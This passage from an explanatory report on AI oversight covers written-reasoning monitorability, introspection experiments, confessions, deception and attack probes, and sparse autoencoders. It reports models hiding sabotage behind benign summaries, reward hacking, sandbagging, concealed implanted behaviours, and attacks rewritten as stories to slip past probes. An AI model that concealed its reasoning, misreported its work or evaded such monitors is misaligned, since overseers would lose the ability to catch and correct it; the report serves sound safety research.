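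For this reason, some developers avoid rewarding models based on their written reasoning. Anthropic (2025) states in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that it also put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Yet Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, so avoiding direct pressure was evidently not enough to keep that control low.

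OpenAI has not established what caused the increase in control, which went along with Astra's growing ability to work without written steps. Astra also uses recurrent depth, which runs layers more than once per token and should allow longer chains of unwritten steps, but OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the greater control. OpenAI is looking for ways to train models towards monitorable reasoning without teaching them to disguise it. Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning for the information it carries about the output. This differs from rewarding reasoning that looks innocent, but any reward on the text gives the model some reason to write for its reader.

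### How much weight the text can bear

Korbak and colleagues argued that written reasoning catches some misconduct that other methods miss, without claiming that it catches everything, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it before they lose it. In a later example, AISI researchers gave Claude models a work history that already included reasoning about sabotage. Among the cases where the model continued the sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, anyone who read only what the model presented to the user would have been misled. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, points out that such evaluators also depend on written reasoning to learn whether a model suspects it is being tested.

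A model's written reasoning can fail as evidence without any visible sign. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious may come from a model with nothing to hide, from one that did the relevant thinking in its activations, or from one that kept the subject out of its text. Regular monitorability scores are meant to give warning, but they can also be wrong. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable during one of these evaluations, the monitor caught fewer of its cheats. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not published the limit.

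The reply is strongest for short inferences, because the evidence that models cannot hide their reasoning comes from problems that take thousands of tokens. A plan to disable a company's monitoring over several hours would probably leave traces in the text. But noticing that 212 tests all use euros takes a single step, and the payment agent could act on it without mentioning it in writing.

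## Asking the model about its own states

The company could ask the payment agent whether it noticed that the tests use only euros. If the agent answers no, that answer might depend on whether its activations represented this fact during the coding task. But the model's training text also contains many examples of programmers explaining that they overlooked a case, so the model could give the same answer whatever those activations held. The company can't tell which happened by asking follow-up questions, because the model can answer those from general knowledge too.

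A model's correct answer about itself can come from general knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model, which is true but may only reflect its training. Lindsey therefore sets three conditions besides accuracy for introspective awareness. First, the description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Second, this dependence must run through the model's internals and not through text it has already written, since a model can also learn about itself by reading its own output. Third, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely have a tendency to say a particular word. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this third condition.

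### Concept injection

To check a model's answer about its internal state, a researcher needs to know the state independently. Lindsey therefore put known states into a Claude model. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, such as "bread", he asked the model to talk about the word and recorded the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for the chosen word.

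In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He added the "bread" vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before this question until the end of the reply. This is ordinary steering, except that the researcher examines the model's report of the change. Injection worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

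A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards bread will tend to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one such case, the model denied any injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and changed its answer.

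At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models Lindsey tested did worse. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions with an obvious "no" answer did not produce more "yes" answers, so the vectors were not simply biasing the model toward "yes".

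In one failure, the model reported no injected thought even though the injection had affected its text. With the vector for "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model stop addressing the question.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model consults its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. He forced the model to answer "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. When he had also added the "bread" vector to its activations while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own. Adding the vector only after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model's account of what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. When it accepted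 the word, it also invented a reason for having thought of bread, so its reply presented a claim with some internal basis and a confabulation in the same tone.

### Replications

Only Anthropic can inject vectors into Claude, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with published weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) used smaller models and looked for the parts of the network responsible for the models' responses.

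| Model | Claims a detection when there is an injection | Also names the right concept | Claims a detection when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
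| Gemma 3 27B with its refusal direction removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before its chat training (Macar and colleagues) | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Qwen and Llama figures come from each model's best layers and leave out incoherent replies, and Qwen's two figures come from different layers. The Gemma figures of 10.8% and 4.6% are for a fairly weak injection, and a stronger one raised detection to about 39%, still without false alarms.

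In the last row, the model reports an injection about equally often whether or not there is one, so its answers carry no information. Macar and colleagues traced the change in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. The ability to detect injections appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, but not when they trained it only to imitate good answers. The pairs did not need to cover any particular subject, so the ability seems to be a by-product of this kind of training.

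In Gemma, the researchers found a group of features in the later layers that push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injected vector activates many weaker features in the layers just after the injection. Together, these suppress the default, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in even later layers.

The models' mistakes fit that separation. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, but Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. They argue that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. On this view, correct names come from the steering itself, which makes the injected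 word more likely.

A model's denial that it has an internal state is weak evidence that the state is absent. Macar and colleagues suspected that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusals did raise detection of injected concepts, but it also caused some false alarms. A single trained vector, added to the model throughout, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without any false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied an injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. Reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect.

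A model's denial can be weak evidence that no injection occurred. Suppose half of 100 trials contain an injection, and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. It then answers "no" in 90 trials, 40 of which contain an injection.

### What the models are detecting

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether passing Lindsey's test shows that a model monitors its own states. In that test, the statements "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept.

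Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original test, but they often labelled these new trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models could be responding to anything irregular, which would explain both results. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew unusually long could also pass the original test without any introspection.

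Lederman and Mahowald ran other controls on Qwen3-235B. At many layers, an injection made the model about as likely to claim that *another* model had received one as to claim that it had itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, on 29% of trials a steered Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, and on 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At layers of this kind, none of these rates reached the rate for the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald consider the introspection effect there robust against these controls. They find the evidence at other layers harder to interpret.

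The circuit in Gemma is not enough to tell which of the two readings is right. It shows that detection involves more than a general push towards "yes", but an anomaly detector would also be expected to respond to disturbances in many directions. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with access to the strongest models must now show that theirs are different. That burden of proof seems rightly placed. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude model, so their result doesn't refute his, but Anthropic could easily run the control they added.

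Singh and colleagues also found a flaw in a different kind of self-access experiment. Researchers compute a label from a model's activations, such as which side of a dividing line they fall on, then show the model examples and ask it to predict the label for new inputs. Models can do this, but their success is weak evidence that they read their own activations, because simple classifiers trained only on the input's embeddings did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

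The same comparison applies to the payment agent. If a second model that has read only the transcript can predict the agent's answers about itself equally well, those answers contain no privileged information.

Injection experiments also don't test the case an operator cares about most, which is whether a model can report an observation that arose in the course of its own work, such as the missing yen. The researchers created the state artificially and usually warned the model that they might. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

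### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can also train models to answer such questions if they have a source of correct answers. Confidence is the easiest case, because a developer can ask factual questions and check the replies. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right.

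The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they would choose the same answer if asked repeatedly, which operators can already measure by repeating the question. Consistent answers are often accurate, but a model that is consistently wrong would also tend to be confident, and that is when a warning would be most useful.

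Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their correct answers from interpretability experiments. They trained models to give three types of explanation:

- **What a direction represents.** The model receives a vector and describes the inputs that activate it. If the vector responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The training answers come from existing descriptions of directions that another method had extracted.
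- **What an activation does.** The model predicts whether patching an activation from one run into another would change the output, and to what. The training answer is the result of carrying out the patch.
- **Which part of the input mattered.** The model predicts whether its answer would change without some of the text, such as a hint that the answer is B. The training answer comes from running the prompt again without the hint.

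This last type is relevant to the hints that models leave out of their written reasoning, because a model that reliably predicted such changes could still reveal a hint's influence. For a single known hint, rerunning the prompt without the hint is simpler and more trustworthy. The trained explanation would be useful when there are too many possible causes to remove one at a time.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can, using Llama 3.1 8B as the model to explain. A copy trained to describe directions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions on directions it had not seen. Qwen3 8B, trained for the same task, scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. The gap was wider on whole activations, which the explainers had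 not trained on. When scored on how well their descriptions predicted where the vector would be active, the copy got about 50, Qwen about 21 and the larger Llama at best about 34. The researchers found signs of a self-explanation advantage for all three types of explanation.

The advantage is real, but it is not limited to a model explaining itself. Llama 3 8B, an older, related model, explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as the copy did. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, as Li and colleagues observe. The explainer is also a retrained copy describing the original, so it is not quite reporting on its own current state. Its answers can only be as good as the experiments behind them, and the reference descriptions scored 43 on the prediction measure, where 100 is perfect.

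### Implanted behaviours as an answer key

Another way to obtain correct answers is to create the thing that the model must report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of variants of one model, each with a behaviour they had chosen. One variant played down fire risks, for example, and another introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers can attach to a model, to make each variant describe its own behaviour when asked. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible inventions.

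The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter named the right behaviour in one of its ten guesses 59% of the time. It succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads activations or weights. The models used to train the adapter had not been taught concealment in this way, so the adapter had generalised somewhat beyond its training.

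That generalisation was weaker in other tests. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher while behaving normally otherwise. In at least some runs, the method detected that seven of them complied with harmful requests, but the adapter never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 habits that served a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it, but never revealed the aim. An operator could therefore learn that an agent rounds badly without learning that it writes code to satisfy tests.

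False alarms are the method's main weakness. When applied to a model with none of the training behaviours, the adapter still tends to report some of them. For two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of replies said the model was underperforming, but 15.8% of replies from comparable models that did not deliberately underperform made the same claim. That difference could help an investigator who can sample many replies and compare models, but a single reply would be weak evidence.

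Very small adapters also work. On one model, adding a single vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which suggests that the model already had the information and needed only a small change to output it. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense. The descriptions cover tendencies that the model acquired in training, so they could help identify what changed between two versions. They do not cover what the model represented during a particular run.

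### Confessions

OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions comes closer to what an operator needs after a task. The company trained GPT-5 Thinking to report, on request after answering, whether it had kept to the letter and spirit of its instructions. A grader rewarded this confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the original answer. If the payment agent has cheated on its tests, admitting this does not lower its reward in training. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy the grader.

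OpenAI tested the model for invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and cheating for reward, in situations unlike its training. The model often confessed to misconduct that its answer had left out, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. Averaged over the tests, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of runs. Because that figure includes runs in which the model behaved well, the share of misconduct it left unconfessed is higher. If it misbehaved in 20% of runs, it failed to confess in 22% of those.

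The grader can reward only what it can judge. It could establish that the payment code fails for yen, and perhaps that the agent never mentioned this, but it would be much harder to establish whether the agent had noticed the gap before writing the code. Training could therefore teach the model to confess what a grader would probably find, which looks the same as honesty until the model does something no grader would find. Similarly, the models that Yax and colleagues trained learned a signal that matched the right answer in familiar cases but diverged from it elsewhere.

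### When an answer is worth having

Asking takes little effort, and anyone who can prompt the model can do it. The trained methods generally require more. Li and colleagues' explainers need the model's activations for two of their three tasks, and an adapter needs the model's weights, as well as hundreds of purpose-built models before its first use. A developer could offer either method through an interface, but with the access they have now, most operators can use only plain questions and confessions out of these methods.

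A model disposed to hide something can also lie about it when questioned, and even a model with nothing to hide may have learned to deny internal states. Separate verbalizers don't depend on the cooperation of the model they read, although they can confabulate too. The adapter results are somewhat encouraging because they came from models trained not to reveal their secrets. But researchers had implanted those secrets, and one that arose in ordinary training might be harder to bring out.

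A low rate of false alarms is not enough to make a "yes" trustworthy. Suppose a state occurs in one run out of 1,000, and the model reports it 20% of the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it is absent. A test of 100 trials without the state could easily produce no false alarms at that 1% rate. But in 100,000 runs, the operator would get 20 true reports and 999 false ones. The reports would still narrow the search if someone could check them by other means.

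The company can make checking easier by asking about the code instead of the agent's state. An engineer can check the answer to "For which refunds would your code give the wrong amount?" in a few minutes. If the agent answers "yen", it doesn't matter whether the agent consulted an earlier state or reread its code. The company still has to test other currencies if the agent answers "none".

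## Probes that detect one named state

A developer can use a probe to check for an internal state without relying on what the payment agent says about itself. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations the model produces while it works to compute a score for one state named in advance, such as "this code only fits the tests". The probe is separate from the model, so it can still give a high score when the model habitually denies having internal states.

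### From labelled examples to a score

Training a probe starts with examples whose answers somebody knows. For *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers trained one probe on code that hard-coded the expected results and code that solved the task properly. The developer runs the model on each example, records the activation *h* at one layer and labels it 1 or 0. A linear probe then computes

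*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a direction, *b* is a constant, and σ (the sigmoid function) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. If *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the sum is 1.5 and *p* is 0.82. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the model, until *p* is close to 1 for most positive examples and close to 0 for most negative ones.

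A simpler method, difference of means, sets *w* to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. Lindsey's "bread" vector was computed this way. This method doesn't account for how much each number in the activation varies for unrelated reasons, but a related method, linear discriminant analysis, does.

The developer usually trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on examples left out of training. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried this on three small models, using probes for whether a model's own answer was correct. Their best probes were near the middle of each network. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

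### Measuring a probe

The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives.

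AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but an alarm uses only one. A more practical measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For instance, the threshold can be set so that 1% of negative examples exceed it, and recall is then the share of positive examples that exceed it. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. Its average AUROC was above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of such conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language model they used as a monitor caught 55% but required far more computation.

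As with a model's own answers, even excellent figures can produce poor alarms when the state is rare. Take a probe with 99% recall and 1% false positives, watching for a state that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations. In a million conversations:

- 100 contain the state, and the probe flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 1 in 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 9 in 100.

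The score *p* has the same problem. Developers often train probes on sets in which half the examples are positive. A score of 0.99 may be well calibrated for such a set, where it means odds of 99 to 1. For a state that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, which is again a probability of about 1%.

An alert that reads "Deception detected, 99% confidence" would mislead almost everyone who received it. A better alert would read: "This conversation scored above a level that 1 in 100 ordinary conversations reach. We expect about 1 in 100 of these alerts to be real. We trained the probe on role-played lies. Please check the transcript." The developer can estimate the share of real alerts by investigating a random sample, if someone can establish the truth in each case.

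The response to an alert should also suit its reliability. Stopping an agent on every alarm would be wrong 99 times in 100, but a second check might be worthwhile. If that check catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, it leaves about 89 true alarms and 100 false ones. This assumes the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both respond to the same misleading words.

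### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has put probes into production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the problems they met with Gemini 2.5 Flash, including how to turn a score for every token into a single alarm.

Suppose an alarm goes off when a prompt's overall score is above zero. In a 1,000-token prompt, ten consecutive tokens contain an attack and score 8 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.91, so the attack goes undetected. Using the highest score would catch it, but would also cause a false alarm if one token in a harmless prompt scored 8 and the rest −1. Using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens avoids both errors, because it gives 8 for the attack and −0.1 for the harmless prompt.

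The same trade-off appeared in tests on very long prompts, mostly made up of computer code.

| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe, highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
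| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

For the last column, another model rewrote each attack as a story. The selected probe handled long prompts well despite being trained only on short ones, but it missed more than 40% of these rewritten attacks. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

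Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best results. The probe decides the clear cases, and Flash reads the prompts with intermediate scores, about 8% of the total. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well against attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

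These probes are useful mainly because they take little compute to run. Another model could usually tell from a request's text whether it asks for an attack, without seeing any activations. An operator who wants to know whether an agent is lying needs privileged information, which is in the activations but can't be inferred from the text. It is much harder to test whether a probe provides that.

### Probes for deception

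In 2025, Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception, using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and role-playing scenarios. It then tested them in more realistic situations, including ones where a model conceals insider trading or sandbags. According to Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, the probes performed strongly in several settings, but not well enough to serve as the only defence.

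A later experiment with Apollo's datasets shows that a probe's performance can depend heavily on how closely its training data match the situations where it is used. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these situations reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. The first probe relied partly on surface features of the role-play examples.

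*Rift* (2026) reports a far more promising result for small models. A probe trained on lies in English separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and another transferred from one family of models to others. But generalizing to a new language is a smaller step than generalizing from role-played lies to deliberate underperformance. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) finds that different kinds of deception need different probes, and recommends targeted probes or combinations of them over a universal detector.

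It can also be hard to tell which responses to label as deceptive. In the insider-trading test, the prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an illegal tip and must later answer its boss's questions. If Alpha denies having had the tip, the model may be deceiving someone, or it may be playing a character who does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A prompt may even change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Labelling "I am Qwen" as a lie could then train a probe on an honest mistake.

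AISI tried to solve this by training 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed and using their written reasoning to confirm what they believed. It tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, including Apollo's. The probes did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. The trained models are probably closer to what an operator should worry about, since a dangerous model could lie without being asked.

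Even a perfect lie detector would miss deception that uses only true statements, such as the payment agent's misleading summary.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract its vector automatically, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model answers under prompts that bring out the trait and under prompts that suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. A developer can then monitor how far new activations lie along the vector.

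Persona vectors can also help show how further training changed a model, which single transcripts cannot show. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predicted such shifts, and that adding the corresponding vector induced the misbehaviour while subtracting it suppressed it.

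A vector or probe may cover only part of the state it is named after. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the answers used to build an "evil" vector into four types of evil. Cruelty out of wounded pride and harm in the name of an ideal were both rare, so a model that does harm for what it considers a good cause might still get a low "evil" score. Mahadik and Skapars found a similar problem with sycophancy probes. Their five datasets fell into two groups, and probes trained on one group did poorly on the other. Probes restricted to a few directions derived from personas, such as "flatterer" and "blunt advisor", transferred better between the groups.

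### Has the probe found a belief?

Suppose a probe for truth gives a low score to "the refund code is correct" as the agent writes that sentence. Whether the score shows that the agent doesn't believe the sentence depends on what the probe's direction represents.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word alone does not separate them. Finally, it trains a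 probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The first term is zero when they add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. When the prompt included a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

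However, a probe can minimize this loss without detecting knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero loss. Let *f* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *f* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *f*. Both terms of the loss are then zero.

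The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted her opinion. In the payment case, such a probe might report the engineer's opinion of the code as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different way of normalising the activations to counter this. That may change which property the probe picks up, but a probe for any of these properties can still achieve a low loss.

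Training a probe on labelled statements avoids the banana problem, but people can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. The probe could have learned any of these properties instead of truth. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore set four conditions for treating a representation as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

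**Accuracy** requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer. Truth probes generally do well here. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs above 0.95 for probes on Llama 3.3 70B when each was tested on the kinds of statement it was trained on.

**Coherence** requires a probe's readings to be logically consistent with each other and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. Some early probes failed on negation. Adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut their accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence may be improving, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions for affirmative sentences and for sentences in general agree more closely in more capable models.

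**Uniformity** requires the same reading method to work across subjects. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored about 0.55, close to chance, when the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists, but training on one kind may not find it.

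**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers. The direction that works best as a detector may therefore have little to do with how the model produces its answers, although one failed intervention does not rule out a role for it.

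A typical truth probe meets the accuracy condition and partly meets the coherence and uniformity conditions, but the evidence that it meets the use condition is weak. An alert based on such a probe should report that the model's activations resembled those seen with false statements, not that the model disbelieves what it wrote.

The score can still be informative alongside other evidence. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. They scored false claims those figures would have accepted, using a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training the model to play the characters raised the score by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims 14% of the time when challenged. In a model with emergent misalignment, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by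 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. But a deeper form of character training raised the score by only 0.12 and led the model to defend its claims 62% of the time, so a larger rise in the score does not always mean that a model defends its claims more often. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### Correlates, unfamiliar inputs and unnamed states

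Better training data can remove some misleading correlates. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter, a probe for correctness may learn to detect length. Bhandari and colleagues added "True" to half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, added "False" to the rest, and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Answer length was then useless as a clue. On two of the three models, the new probes did worse than ordinary ones on familiar questions, where shortcuts help. On new datasets, they did better in five of six comparisons, but their AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.74.

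Examples from the setting where a probe will be used also help improve it. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with as few as 32 such examples. But for the states that matter most, such as a deliberate plan to deceive the operator, a developer may not have even one example it can label with confidence.

Someone has to name a state before a probe can be built to detect it. Nobody at the payment company thought of yen, so nobody would have asked for a probe for it. A probe for code that only fits the tests might have raised an alarm, but the alert would not have mentioned currencies. Running many probes covers more states but also produces more false alarms. With 50 independent probes, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 39% of ordinary runs would set off at least one.

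## Labelled features and traced decisions

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can pick up states that nobody has named in advance. It is a small neural network that learns to break a model's activations into components called features, and people work out afterwards what each one represents. If the payment agent noticed that its tests used only euros, a feature for something like "incomplete tests" might be active.

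### Finding the features

The autoencoder receives an activation *h* and computes a strength *f* for each of its features, which can number in the millions. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero. Each feature also has a direction *d* in activation space. Multiplying every direction by its strength and adding up the results gives a reconstruction of the activation:

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

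Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to minimise this loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which favours explaining each activation with few features, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. Some newer versions use other penalties for the same purpose.

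The earlier example of three concepts stored in two numbers shows why the penalty matters. A was (1, 0), B was (−0.5, 0.87) and C was (−0.5, −0.87), so when A and B are both present the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 reconstruct it exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. If *λ* is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the correct description and 0.5 for the one that includes C.

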